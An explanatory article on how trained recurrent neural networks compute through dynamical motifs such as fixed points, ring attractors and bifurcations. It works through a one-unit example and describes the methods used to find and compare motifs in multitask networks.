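# Dynamical motifs in recurrent neural networks: how reusable pieces of dynamics carry out a computation over time

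## What is a dynamical motif, and how can a network compute with one?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network with feedback, so the activity of its units at each moment depends on both the current input and their own activity a moment before. This feedback lets an RNN keep a signal after the input ends, add up evidence that arrives in pieces, or delay a response. Engineers have used RNNs for speech recognition and translation, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training specifies what an RNN should output but not how it should compute that output. To find out how a trained network does this, researchers treat it as a dynamical system, which is a set of variables and the rules for how they change over time. A dynamical motif is a piece of the network's dynamics that does one job, such as storing a direction or sorting inputs into two categories,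 and can do the same job in several tasks.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what neural networks do by their internal workings, want a unit of explanation about the size of a dynamical motif. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that single neurons reveal little when a network spreads its information over directions that many neurons share. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), layers and other architectural parts are no better as natural units. The whole network can't serve as the unit either, because it is what researchers are trying to explain.

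### The update rule and its fixed points

At each time step an RNN applies the same rule to its own activity. In the form that Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, used for most of their networks, and leaving out the noise, the rule is

h(t+1) = (1 − γ) h(t) + γ σ(W h(t) + V u(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the state, the list of all unit activities at time t, and u(t) is the input. The matrix W contains the strengths of the connections between units, V contains the strengths of those from the inputs, and b adds a constant to each unit's total input. Applying the function σ to this total makes the system nonlinear. The number γ sets how much of the old state is replaced at each step. Driscoll and colleagues chose 0.2, so four fifths of each unit's activity carries over. The output is a linear function of the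 state. In a network of 256 units, the state is a point in 256-dimensional space, and its path over time is called its trajectory.

Nearly everything that follows already happens in a network with one unit. Set γ to 1, the unit's connection to itself to 2, the input weight to 1 and the constant push to zero, and take for σ the function tanh, which squashes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The rule becomes

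x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u)

A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. With u = 0, the unit has three fixed points, one at 0 and the others near +0.957 and −0.957.

They differ in what happens close by. Shift the state slightly off a fixed point x\*, and one step later the gap has changed by a factor equal to the slope of the rule at that point, which for this unit is 2(1 − x\*²). At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17. The gap shrinks to a sixth with every step, and the fixed point is stable. At 0 the slope is 2, so the gap doubles and the fixed point is unstable. A larger network has a matrix in place of the slope, recording how much each unit's next value changes with each unit's present value. The eigenvectors of that matrix are patterns of activity that the linearised rule only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue of each is the factor per step.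 An eigenvalue below 1 in size means that the state falls back along that pattern, one above 1 means that it moves away, and one very close to 1 means that it does neither. (For models in continuous time the dividing line is a real part of 0 instead of a size of 1.)

Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest case is a stable fixed point. The states that end up at a given attractor form its basin of attraction. In the one-unit network, every negative state flows to −0.957 and every positive state to +0.957, and the unstable point at 0 is the border between the two basins. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, proved this for a family of recurrent cells whose equation reduces to this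 unit for one choice of constants. They also showed that when the self-connection is 1 or less, the cell has a single stable state at 0 and retains no memory. Above 1, that state becomes unstable and a stable state appears on either side of it, which gives the cell its two memories.

A network with two or more units can also have saddles, which are fixed points that attract along some directions and repel along others. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, illustrate this with a two-variable system that has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at (0, 0). Trajectories from a wide region approach the saddle along its attracting direction, then leave to the left or right along the repelling one. A saddle with a single repelling direction can so sort a large volume of states into two outcomes, which is why saddles are important for decisions.

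### Writing and holding one bit

Suppose the unit starts at −0.957, which we read as a stored "no". To change it to "yes", an input has to push the state above 0. A constant input also changes the rule the state follows, and therefore the fixed points.

As u rises from 0, the lower stable point and the unstable point move towards each other. At u = 0.5 they are near −0.80 and −0.59, and the upper stable point is near +0.99. The two points meet where the slope equals 1. Solving 2(1 − x²) = 1 gives x ≈ −0.707, and substituting this into the rule gives u ≈ 0.533. Above this value, only the upper stable point remains. A qualitative change like this is called a bifurcation, and one in which a stable and an unstable point merge and vanish is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. By symmetry, the upper point disappears when u falls below −0.533. Between the two values, the unit has both memories,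 and its past determines which one it is in. *Bifurcation and Stability Analysis of Bistable Neuromodules* (2016) describes the same arrangement, with folds at the edges of the bistable range, for a single self-connected neuron whose activity decays.

Now apply a pulse of u = 1, first for two steps and then, from the same start, for three.

| Step | Input, short pulse | State | Input, long pulse | State |
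|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | −0.96 | | −0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.72 | 1 | −0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.42 | 1 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.69 | 1 | +0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | +0.31 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.94 | 0 | +0.55 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.95 | 0 | +0.80 |
| 7 | 0 | −0.96 | 0 | +0.92 |

The pulse puts the unit in a writing regime with one attractor, near +0.99, which the unit moves toward from any starting state. When the pulse ends, the two attractors return and the unit enters a holding regime, where it settles at the attractor whose basin it is in. If the pulse ends after two steps, the state is at −0.42, still on the "no" side, and it slides back. If the pulse ends after three, the state has reached +0.16 and the memory flips, even though the state is still far from its final value.

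The strength of the pulse also matters, but its effect is not proportional. At u = 0.5 the lower attractor still exists, so the state rises no higher than about −0.80 however long the pulse lasts, and the memory survives. At u = 0.6 the attractor is gone, but the state still needs twelve steps to cross 0 because it moves by less than 0.04 per step in the region around −0.7, where the two fixed points used to be. Sussillo and Barak call places where the state barely moves, but which are not true fixed points, slow points. They argue that slow points can be as informative about a network's mechanism as fixed points are.

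The weights stay the same throughout the computation. The input determines which dynamics apply, and when the dynamics switch, only the network's state at that moment carries over.

The same mechanism appears in a network that nobody designed to have it. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three separate bits, each set by a brief pulse. They searched numerically for fixed points and found eight attractors, one for each combination of bits. Saddles lay between the attractors and played the same role as 0 does for the single unit. When the researchers gradually strengthened one pulse, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle each time and fell back, until a slightly stronger pulse carried it over to the next memory.

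Memories of this kind can last through hundreds of later inputs. Vecoven and colleagues gave networks a series of 600 random numbers and trained them to output the first one. The two standard designs, LSTM and GRU, did no better than guessing, with a mean squared error of about 1. The better of two designs built from bistable cells had an error of 0.0005.

### What different attractors can store

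A network with several isolated point attractors can store one item from a list by settling into one of them. Two attractors can store a yes or no, and eight can store three bits. They also reduce the effect of noise, because any disturbance too small to push the network out of an attractor's basin dies away. Khona and Fiete describe an example in a motor area of the mouse brain, where activity drifts towards one of two states while the animal waits to respond to a cue. When experimenters disturb this activity, it either recovers fully or jumps to the opposite state, and after a jump the mouse takes the wrong action.

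To hold a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the position of an eye, a network needs a continuum of resting states, which a line attractor provides. The simplest line attractor is a unit with the rule x(t+1) = x(t) + u. Every state is a fixed point when u = 0, so the unit keeps a running total of its inputs. But if its self-connection is slightly too weak, at 0.99 instead of 1, the unit loses almost two thirds of the total within a hundred steps. Khona and Fiete point out that line attractors of this sort require feedback that cancels decay precisely.

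If the quantity is an angle, the two ends of the line must join to form a ring attractor. It can store the direction of a stimulus or the direction an animal's head points. In the head-direction circuit of mammals, population activity lies on a one-dimensional ring even during REM sleep, and Khona and Fiete consider these recordings arguably the most direct evidence for continuous attractors in any brain. A plane attractor stores two quantities at once. Driscoll and colleagues found one in tasks where the network had to compare the strengths of two successive stimuli, for which a ring is not enough because it stores only a stimulus's direction. An attractor may also be a cycle that the state keeps moving around, which suits rhythms and timed sequences.

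The flexibility of continuous attractors makes them less stable. They correct noise that pushes the state off the line or ring, but not noise that pushes it along the attractor, so small errors add up and the state drifts. According to Khona and Fiete, the variance of this drift grows in proportion to KT/N, where K is the number of stored dimensions, T is the elapsed time and N is the number of neurons, so memory is steadier in larger networks. Continuous attractors are also fragile, and a ring breaks up into separate points if the connections lose enough of their symmetry. Trained networks have approximate continuous attractors, with eigenvalues close to 1 along the attractor and below 1 across it, which are good enough for trials lasting a second or two.

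### From attractors to motifs

Driscoll and colleagues treat the fixed points that exist under a given input as a skeleton, and they define a dynamical motif as the flow of states around that skeleton which carries out a computation. The motif includes the flow because the flow determines which attractor the state moves to. To count as a motif, the flow must do some part of the task. A motif is also specific to an input. In the tasks they studied, the inputs stay constant, apart from noise, for a stretch of the trial and then change abruptly. Each stretch is called a task period, and typical ones are stimulus, memory and response. Within each period, the network amounts to a separate dynamical system with its own fixed points. The one-unit network has two motifs, a writing motif under u = 1 and a holding motif under u = 0.

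Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the definition fits less well when inputs vary continuously, as in tracking a moving target. In their summary of the paper, they describe motifs more loosely as recurring patterns of neural activity. The stricter definition is more useful because two networks can show similar activity for different reasons, and a motif should be the cause of the activity.

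Driscoll and colleagues treat two inputs as giving the same motif if the relevant fixed points persist and keep their stability as one input is gradually changed into the other. The fixed points don't have to stay in the same positions, because they nearly always shift a little when an input changes. In the single unit, the three fixed points shift between u = 0 and u = 0.5 but none vanishes, so both inputs give the same motif. The inputs u = 0 and u = 1 give distinct motifs because a bifurcation occurs between them, at u = 0.533.

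A system is compositional if it reuses the same parts in different combinations. A network can have motifs without being compositional. Suppose that one task asks for the sign of the last pulse and another asks for the opposite sign. Both require the network to remember a sign. A network could use a separate pair of attractors for each task, and each pair would be a motif. It could also use one pair for both tasks and change only how it stores the sign or reads it out. Only the second network is compositional, and only there should learning one task make the other easier to learn. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, Sussillo compares motifs to kitchen tools, which a cook combines differently for different dishes. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on up to 15 tasks to see which of the two solutions training produces, and they report that tasks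 with similar demands mostly share their motifs.

### When two systems compute the same thing

To say that a motif recurs in another network, we need a definition of sameness that does not depend on which unit does what or on the scale of the activity. The standard definition is topological conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if a relabelling of states turns every trajectory of one into a trajectory of the other. The relabelling must be reversible, and continuous in both directions so that neighbouring states remain neighbours. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, write the condition as h(f(x)) = g(h(x)), where f is the rule of the first system, g is the rule of the second and h is the relabelling. Running the first system for one step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling first and then running the second system for one step.

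The single unit has a neat example. Give each state x the new name y = artanh(x), where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The rule for y is then

y(t+1) = 2 tanh(y(t)) + u

This network performs the same computation as before, although comparing only the sizes of the activities would suggest a different system. Its states range over all numbers instead of staying between −1 and 1, and its memories are at ±1.915. A pulse of u = 1 moves the state from −1.915 to −0.915, then −0.447, then +0.161, so flipping the bit still takes three steps. The bifurcation still occurs at 0.533.

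No reversible relabelling can make the holding regime match the writing regime. Such a relabelling preserves the number of fixed points, and the holding regime has three while the writing regime has one.

Conjugacy also ignores differences that might matter, such as how fast activity decays. A unit that halves its activity at every step is conjugate to one that keeps only a fifth of it, because raising the size of the first unit's activity to the power 2.32, with its sign unchanged, gives the second's. The second unit's activity decays more than twice as fast, so whether the two units perform the same computation depends on whether the task has a deadline.

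## How are motifs found inside a trained network?

A graph of a one-unit network's rule shows its fixed points. A network of 256 units cannot be graphed this way, and its equations can rarely be solved by hand, so researchers search for the fixed points numerically and then analyze the dynamics near each one.

### Searching for fixed points

Running a trained network until its state stops changing finds stable fixed points, and running the dynamics backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but neither method finds saddles. Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* that the states that flow into a saddle have zero measure, so a randomly chosen starting state has zero probability of being one of them.

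Sussillo and Barak got round this by minimising the speed of the state. Hold the input constant and let F(h) be the change that one step of the rule makes to the state h. Their function is

q(h) = ½ |F(h)|²

The function q is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. This is true whether the point attracts or repels, so an optimiser minimising q can reach a saddle as easily as an attractor. In the one-unit network with u = 0, q has peaks at ±0.44. Descent from anywhere between them ends at the unstable fixed point at 0, although the network itself would move away from that point.

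Each descent finds one point, and a large network may have many. The full procedure is:

1. Run the trained network on ordinary trials and record its states.
2. Switch off the noise and hold the input at the value of interest.
3. Minimise q from many of the recorded states.
4. Keep the end points where q is below a chosen tolerance, and merge duplicates.
5. Compute the matrix of slopes at each remaining point, and its eigenvalues.

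In the three-bit memory network, Sussillo and Barak started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were the memories, 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The number of starting states varies widely between studies. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000, while *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each rhythm, all close to the average activity. No number of starting states guarantees that the search finds every fixed point.

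A descent can also end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. According to *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, a slow point can be treated like a fixed point if the leftover drift is much smaller than the change the linear approximation predicts.

In practice, researchers set a tolerance for q. Driscoll and colleagues accepted values from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻¹⁵, depending on which dynamics they wanted to highlight. Since q is half the squared step, this range covers steps from about 0.045 down to 4 × 10⁻⁸. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring dynamics from neural activity, used 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for motor cortex recordings. The number of "fixed points" reported in a paper therefore depends partly on the tolerance.

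The procedure is still standard. The survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes it in nearly its original form, and *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) provides it as a ready-made tool.

### Reading the dynamics around a fixed point

Close to a fixed point, a small displacement δ from it changes approximately linearly:

δ(t+1) ≈ J δ(t)

J, the matrix of slopes, is called the Jacobian. Its eigenvalues determine how fast displacements grow or shrink, as well as stability. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ of size below 1, a displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size in −1/ln|λ| steps. That is less than one step for λ = 0.17 and about a hundred steps for λ = 0.99. If a pair of eigenvalues is complex, the state rotates by their angle at each step.

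Linearisation can work even far from the fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, which a constant input selected. The state travelled round a loop for each frequency, and they found a fixed point with two unstable directions in the middle of each loop, far from the state. The rotation speed they calculated at that point closely matched the target frequency in every case. To find out why, they compared the linear and quadratic terms of the approximation, and the linear term was at least twice as large on all 51 loops.

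Linearisation has weaker mathematical backing for some motifs than for others. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, cite the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which guarantees that a system near a fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation, provided the fixed point has no neutral direction. Each point on an ideal line or ring attractor has a neutral direction, so the guarantee does not cover them. Smith and colleagues write that this has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

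Eigenvalues also don't always reveal temporary growth. The matrix with rows (0.1, 3) and (0, 0.1) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.1, which suggests rapid decay, yet one step turns the displacement (0, 1) into (3, 0.1). Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, found the same effect in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent image classifier with 4,096 neurons. The largest eigenvalue had a median size of 0.15, but a single step could stretch some displacements by a median factor of 3.2. In a short task period, this early growth could matter more than the eventual decay.

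### One system for each task period

The search for states that stay still requires a constant input. If the input changed at every step, the network's update rule would change with it, and a state that stayed still at one step would move at the next. Driscoll and colleagues chose tasks whose inputs are constant within each task period. During each period the network is therefore an autonomous system, meaning that its update rule does not depend on time, so they can search each period separately.

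Fixed points depend on the input, so each distinct input requires a separate search. During the stimulus period, each stimulus direction is a different constant input with its own fixed points. Periods with identical inputs have the same fixed points. In the MemoryPro task, where the network must respond in the direction of a remembered stimulus, the period before the stimulus and the memory period have the same inputs and differ only in the network's state at the start.

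Researchers also have to decide what constant input to use when they search for fixed points. Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero for the three-bit memory, because they wanted to know what the network does between brief pulses. For the sine waves, they kept the input that selects the frequency, because the fixed points do not exist without it.

### Following fixed points from one input to another

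Separate searches produce separate lists of fixed points, and the lists do not show which point in one corresponds to which in another. Driscoll and colleagues connect them by input interpolation. They replace the two inputs u₁ and u₂ with the mixture

(1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

and raise α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, repeating the search at each step. Plotting the positions of the fixed points against α gives an empirical bifurcation diagram. To compare two tasks in the same period, they interpolate the rule input, which tells the network which task to perform.

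Several to hundreds of other fixed points may move at the same time, which can crowd the diagram, so the researchers pick out one "relevant" fixed point at each step. They run the network from the start of the trial with the mixed input and take the fixed point closest to the network's state at the end of the period being studied. They then measure how far this point moves between neighbouring values of α and track its eigenvalue with the largest real part.

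Here is the same analysis for the one-unit network, starting from the stored "no" and interpolating from u = 0 to u = 1.

| α | Relevant fixed point | Slope there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.957 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | −0.920 | 0.31 |
| 0.40 | −0.873 | 0.48 |
| 0.45 | −0.846 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | −0.802 | 0.71 |
| 0.55 | +0.987 | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | +0.995 | 0.02 |

The fixed point moves a little at each step and stays stable up to 0.50, forming the smooth bridge that indicates a shared motif. The bifurcation occurs between 0.50 and 0.55, where the relevant point jumps by 1.79. A jump like this, or a change of stability, indicates two motifs. Driscoll and colleagues found an unbroken bridge between two tasks that sort stimuli into the same categories, and a break between a task with a delayed response away from the stimulus and one with an immediate response towards it.

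The tolerance affects this diagram too. At α = 0.55 and 0.60, a slow point with q below 10⁻³ remains near where the old fixed point disappeared. With the loosest tolerance Driscoll and colleagues allowed, the search would count it as a fixed point, and the bridge would seem to last until 0.60.

A smooth path between two inputs is evidence that they share a motif. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that a break in the path doesn't rule out a shared motif, because another path between the same inputs might be smooth. Their networks have 20 input dimensions, so nobody can check every path.

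The one-unit network shows how this can happen. It has a single attractor near −0.99 at u = −1 and a single attractor near +0.99 at u = +1. The straight path between these inputs crosses the range of u where the unit has two attractors, so the lower attractor vanishes on the way and the diagram has a break. But if a second input could weaken the unit's self-connection from 2 to 0.5, we could weaken the connection first, then raise u, then restore the connection. The unit would have one attractor throughout, and this attractor would move from near −0.99 to near +0.99 without a break. The second path gives the better answer here, because the network does the same thing under both inputs, drawing every state to one point.

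A smooth bridge isn't conclusive either. With α sampled in steps of 0.05, two bifurcations that cancel out could go undetected between neighbouring values. Following a single relevant point also leaves the others unchecked, so two inputs can share a motif in this sense even if the two complete systems are not topologically conjugate.

### Finding candidates with the task-variance matrix

Interpolation compares two inputs at a time, which is slow for a network trained on 15 tasks with several periods each. To choose which task periods to compare, Driscoll and colleagues adapted a method by Yang and colleagues that measures how much each unit takes part in each task.

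Driscoll and colleagues run the network on a range of stimuli with its internal noise switched off. For each unit and each task period, they compute how much the unit's activity varies from one stimulus to another. They then divide each unit's values by its maximum, which gives a matrix with a row for every task period and a column for every unit. A high entry means that the unit's activity depends strongly on the stimulus in that period. This is a reasonable measure of participation because training penalised activity, so a unit is unlikely to vary without contributing to the task. Yang and colleagues had averaged over time, but Driscoll and colleagues keep the periods separate and include the variation within them because each period has its own dynamics.

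Next they group similar rows and similar columns with Ward's method, which starts with every item on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. This produces a tree, and the researchers must decide where to cut it. They try every number of clusters from 3 to 40 and choose the one with the highest average silhouette score. For each item the score is

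(d_inter − d_intra) / max(d_inter, d_intra)

where d_intra is its average distance to its own cluster and d_inter its average distance to the nearest other cluster. An item at distance 1 from its own cluster and 4 from the next scores 0.75. The cut is still somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers sometimes had to treat two neighbouring clusters as one.

Clusters of units appear only in networks whose activities cannot be negative. Driscoll and colleagues explain this by the need to keep motifs that might interfere with one another in orthogonal directions in state space. Two patterns of activity are orthogonal if multiplying their entries unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. When no entry can be negative, this is possible only if no unit is active in both patterns, so each motif gets its own units. Tanh units can be negative, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal even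 though both use both units, and motifs can be just as separate without having their own units.

The rows of the matrix still help in that case. Driscoll and colleagues compared 48 combinations of network design and training settings, and found that task periods grouped in similar ways in tanh networks, although the units did not. They conclude that these networks also have clusters, along directions that mix many units. The matrix shows where activity overlaps but not what the dynamics do there, so they checked particular pairs using interpolation.

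### Dividing a trajectory into linear pieces

Even with a complete list of fixed points, we still need to determine which one governs the state at a given moment. The nearest one may be the wrong choice. In the one-unit network with u = 0, the state −0.42 is closer to the fixed point at 0 than to the one at −0.957, where it will end up. Linearising around 0 predicts a next state of −0.84, but the actual next state is −0.69. Such errors accumulate over many steps. Smith and colleagues report that with the standard method they could predict only one step at a time, restarting from the network's true state after each step, because longer predictions diverged.

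They addressed this with a switching linear model, a set of linear systems together with a way of choosing which one applies. Their version has its own state a(t) and, leaving out the input, follows

a(t) − e = J(e) (a(t−1) − e)

The matrix J(e) is the RNN's Jacobian at the point e. A small second network, called the expansion network, computes e from the previous state. The researchers train the two networks together, with penalties that push e towards the RNN's fixed points and a(t) towards the RNN's state. After training, the sequence of points e divides a trajectory into segments, each with a known linear rule.

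The number of segments is learned during training, not set in advance. On the three-bit memory task, the model switched among eight clusters of points, one for each memory. On a task where a context signal selects which of two noisy inputs to add up, it used one line attractor per context. Smith and colleagues also applied the model to recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, where it used the same linear system at every time step of every trial and so didn't divide the recordings into segments.

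The drawback is that training the model alongside the RNN can change the RNN. The usual solution to the three-bit task has stable points with saddles between them. After joint training, Smith and colleagues found points that were only marginally stable, both at the memories and between them. The same happened when they started from a network that had already learned the usual solution. On the context task, however, the fixed points hardly changed. The method is therefore better suited to training a network that is easy to analyse than to explaining an existing one.

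### What the search misses, and recent improvements

Changing inputs are the most basic limit, and Sussillo and Barak left them for future work. Hannagan's analysis of the Continuous Thought Machine shows one way to handle them. That network takes 50 internal steps per image, and its memory and attention change at every step. Hannagan froze this context at each step and looked for the fixed point the state would reach if nothing else changed. The search converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. On average, the state was at a distance of 41.4 from the current fixed point but only 5.9 from the previous one, so it follows a moving target one step behind. The frozen fixed points explain the state's path well because the state covers most of the distance to its target in a single step. In a network that relaxes slowly, the state would lag further behind, and the fixed points would explain less of its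 path. Untrained versions of the network also had attracting fixed points, so finding one does not show that training created it.

Searching for states with small q can also miss cycles, because a state on a cycle never stops and q need not be small anywhere along it. Running the network will reveal an attracting cycle but not a saddle cycle. Each state on a cycle of m steps is a fixed point of the rule applied m times, but as Chen and colleagues point out, searching for these points requires knowing the period in advance. They propose matching the network to a simple template instead. Driscoll and colleagues found no cycles in their networks but note that other tasks, such as those with precisely timed responses, may need them.

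Sussillo and Barak's search may also miss ordinary fixed points. Chen and colleagues report that a different technique, which traces curves called directional fibers, found a rather different set of points.

Networks made of ReLU units allow a more systematic search. A ReLU outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged, so the state space divides into regions, each with linear dynamics. Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, solve directly for the fixed point of each region's dynamics and check whether it lies in that region. Most don't, and these are called "virtual" fixed points. They extend the approach to networks in continuous time, where they can also calculate limit cycles. Checking every region can be slow because P ReLU units can create 2^P of them. An earlier algorithm called SCYFI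 saves time by using each virtual point to choose which region to check next.

This shortcut can miss fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes a 128-unit network in which such a search failed to find all 17. The paper's method is guaranteed to find every fixed point with a set amount of computation, but only in piecewise-linear networks of low rank, whose connections confine the dynamics to a few dimensions. With two dimensions and 128 ReLU units, there are at most 8,257 linear regions, few enough to check. No comparable guarantee exists for the tanh and softplus networks used in most studies of motifs.

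A complete list of fixed points does not include the boundaries between basins of attraction, which determine whether a disturbance changes the outcome. Two methods from 2025 trace these boundaries. In *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025) start from a saddle point and find the states that flow into it, extending this set one linear region at a time. Their method assumes that the network's update rule can be run backwards.

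Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, instead train a separate neural network to learn a function ψ of the state that grows exponentially along every trajectory:

ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0)) e^(λt), with λ > 0

States on the boundary never move off it to an attractor, so a suitable ψ is zero there. The method located the boundary between the two memories of a 64-unit RNN, and the pushes it found for crossing that boundary were shorter than pushes aimed straight at the other memory. It also worked on a system with no fixed points, which has two stable cycles separated by an unstable one. The equation has other solutions that are zero in the wrong places, so Dabholkar and Barak had to add training terms to exclude them.

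A search can also find too many fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues observed that fixed points for one task period often persist in others, where the state stays away from them and they do not affect the computation, so they select the fixed point closest to the state. But distance is an imperfect guide. In the sine-wave network, for example, the state never comes near the fixed points that explain its rotation.

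## How do motifs carry a computation through a single trial?

A list of fixed points describes what a network can do under each input. To see which fixed points the network uses, and in what order, we have to follow a whole trial. Driscoll and colleagues did this in a network of 256 units with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which is never negative. They had trained the network only on MemoryPro, a task in which it receives a direction, remembers it and responds towards it.

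The fixation input stays at 1 while the network has to wait, and its drop to 0 is the go signal. Two further inputs, A cos θ and A sin θ, give the direction θ and the strength A of the stimulus. One of the network's three outputs indicates whether it is still waiting, and the other two give the cosine and sine of its response direction. A response is correct if it is within 18 degrees of the target and the network did not respond before the go signal. The stimulus and memory periods each last between 200 and 1,600 milliseconds. The context period before them and the response period after them each last between 300 and 700 milliseconds. Driscoll and colleagues drew these lengths at random, so the network cannot solve the task by timing its response.

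### One trial, period by period

| Period | Fixation input | Stimulus input | State starts | State moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 1 | none | at random | a central fixed point |
| Stimulus | 1 | direction θ | near the centre | a fixed point specific to θ |
| Memory | 1 | none | near that point | the place for θ on a ring |
| Response | 0 | none | on the ring | the place for θ on a rotated ring |

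During the context period, the state settles at a fixed point in the middle of a ring of other fixed points. When the stimulus appears, trajectories that were together at the centre spread out, each towards the fixed points for its stimulus direction.

When the stimulus disappears, the inputs and the fixed points return exactly to what they were in the context period. The state is now near the ring, so it moves to the point on the ring that corresponds to θ and stays there instead of returning to the centre. At the go signal, the ring changes orientation, the state follows, and the outputs begin to indicate θ.

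The same fixed points prepare the network for any stimulus during the context period and store a particular stimulus during the memory period, because the network's state starts in a different place in each period. Each period starts from the state where the previous one ended, and this links the motifs into a computation.

Once the stimulus has gone, the inputs are the same on every trial, whatever the direction was, so the network's state at the handover is its only record of θ. If that state is slightly off the ring, the ring will pull it back, but nothing later in the trial can correct an error in its angle.

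If the centre and the ring both attract, a boundary must separate the states that settle at the centre from those that settle on the ring. A stimulus too weak or brief to push the state across this boundary should leave no memory, just as a short pulse left none in the one-unit network. Driscoll and colleagues did not test this.

The same sequence appears in two other studies. Versteeg and colleagues trained a separate network on 15 tasks and found that its ring rotated in the same way on MemoryPro trials. *JEDI* recovered the sequence from simulated activity: a central point in the context period, followed by direction-specific points in an approximate ring.

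### Holding a memory without acting on it

The network has to hold θ for up to 1.6 seconds without responding. It can do this because most changes in its state h don't affect its outputs. The output is W_out h plus a constant, where W_out has one row for each of the three outputs. A direction in state space is output-null if W_out multiplies changes along it to zero, and output-potent if those changes affect the output. Because the network has 256 units, at least 253 dimensions are output-null.

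A small example shows what the rotation does. Suppose that the state has four coordinates and the outputs read only the last two. During the memory period the ring consists of the states

(cos θ, sin θ, 0, 0)

so both outputs are zero for every θ. After the go signal it consists of

(0.6 cos θ, 0.6 sin θ, 0.8 cos θ, 0.8 sin θ)

This ring has the same radius but is tilted by 53 degrees into the directions that determine the outputs. For a stimulus at 60 degrees, the outputs change from (0, 0) to (0.40, 0.69), which points at 60 degrees.

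A linear network could not wait for a randomly timed go signal before outputting the stimulus direction. Suppose two trials have different stimuli, and let D be the difference between their states when the stimulus ends. Both trials receive the same inputs from then on. If the rule is h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t), those inputs cancel when we subtract one state from the other, so the difference after k steps is AᵏD, whether or not the go signal has come. The network could therefore output the direction at a fixed delay after the stimulus, but the go signal could not trigger it. When Versteeg and colleagues fitted a linear model to activity from their multitask network, the model's memory-period activity had large errors in the output directions, which would have led to early responses.

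The slope of the softplus function depends on a unit's total input and is about 0.02 at −4 but 0.73 at +1. Removing the fixation input changes these totals, so units that hardly reacted to the memory before the go signal can react strongly after it. A change in input can therefore change the effective connections between units, although Driscoll and colleagues did not trace the rotation in this network to particular units.

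They traced the ring from one period to the other by interpolating between the memory input and the response input. A ring was present at every step, so by their definition the two periods share one motif.

### How solid is the ring?

In other networks, the ring may disappear at the go signal. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) analysed MemoryPro in another network trained on 15 tasks. They found the expected ring-like family of nearly neutral fixed points when the fixation input was near 1, but a single stable fixed point when it was 0. Trajectories from many starting states converged to that point. Memory and response would then be two motifs separated by a bifurcation.

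A network like this could still respond correctly if its state passed through output-potent directions on its way to the single fixed point, and did so slowly enough to last the response period. The response would then come from a transient, the path the state takes before it settles, and the fixed point would explain little of it. This mechanism is only a guess, because Hazelden and Shea-Brown were studying how bifurcations affect learning.

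A second doubt is whether the network's state stays still during the memory period. Driscoll and colleagues call the ring approximate, and their tolerance for fixed points admits states that still move slowly. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) examined this movement in the 256-unit multitask network in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, fitting a two-dimensional surface to simulated trajectories and cubic equations to the flow on it. In their model, the ring is a slow loop with only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. A trajectory on each side leads from the unstable point to the stable one.

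Marraffa and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce such a loop than a true ring attractor. Small changes in the weights can break a continuous ring, but the loop survives them because it attracts nearby states faster than they move along it. The number of fixed points is less certain than the drift, since the second unstable point comes from solving the fitted equations, which had a normalised error of about 0.1 on test trajectories.

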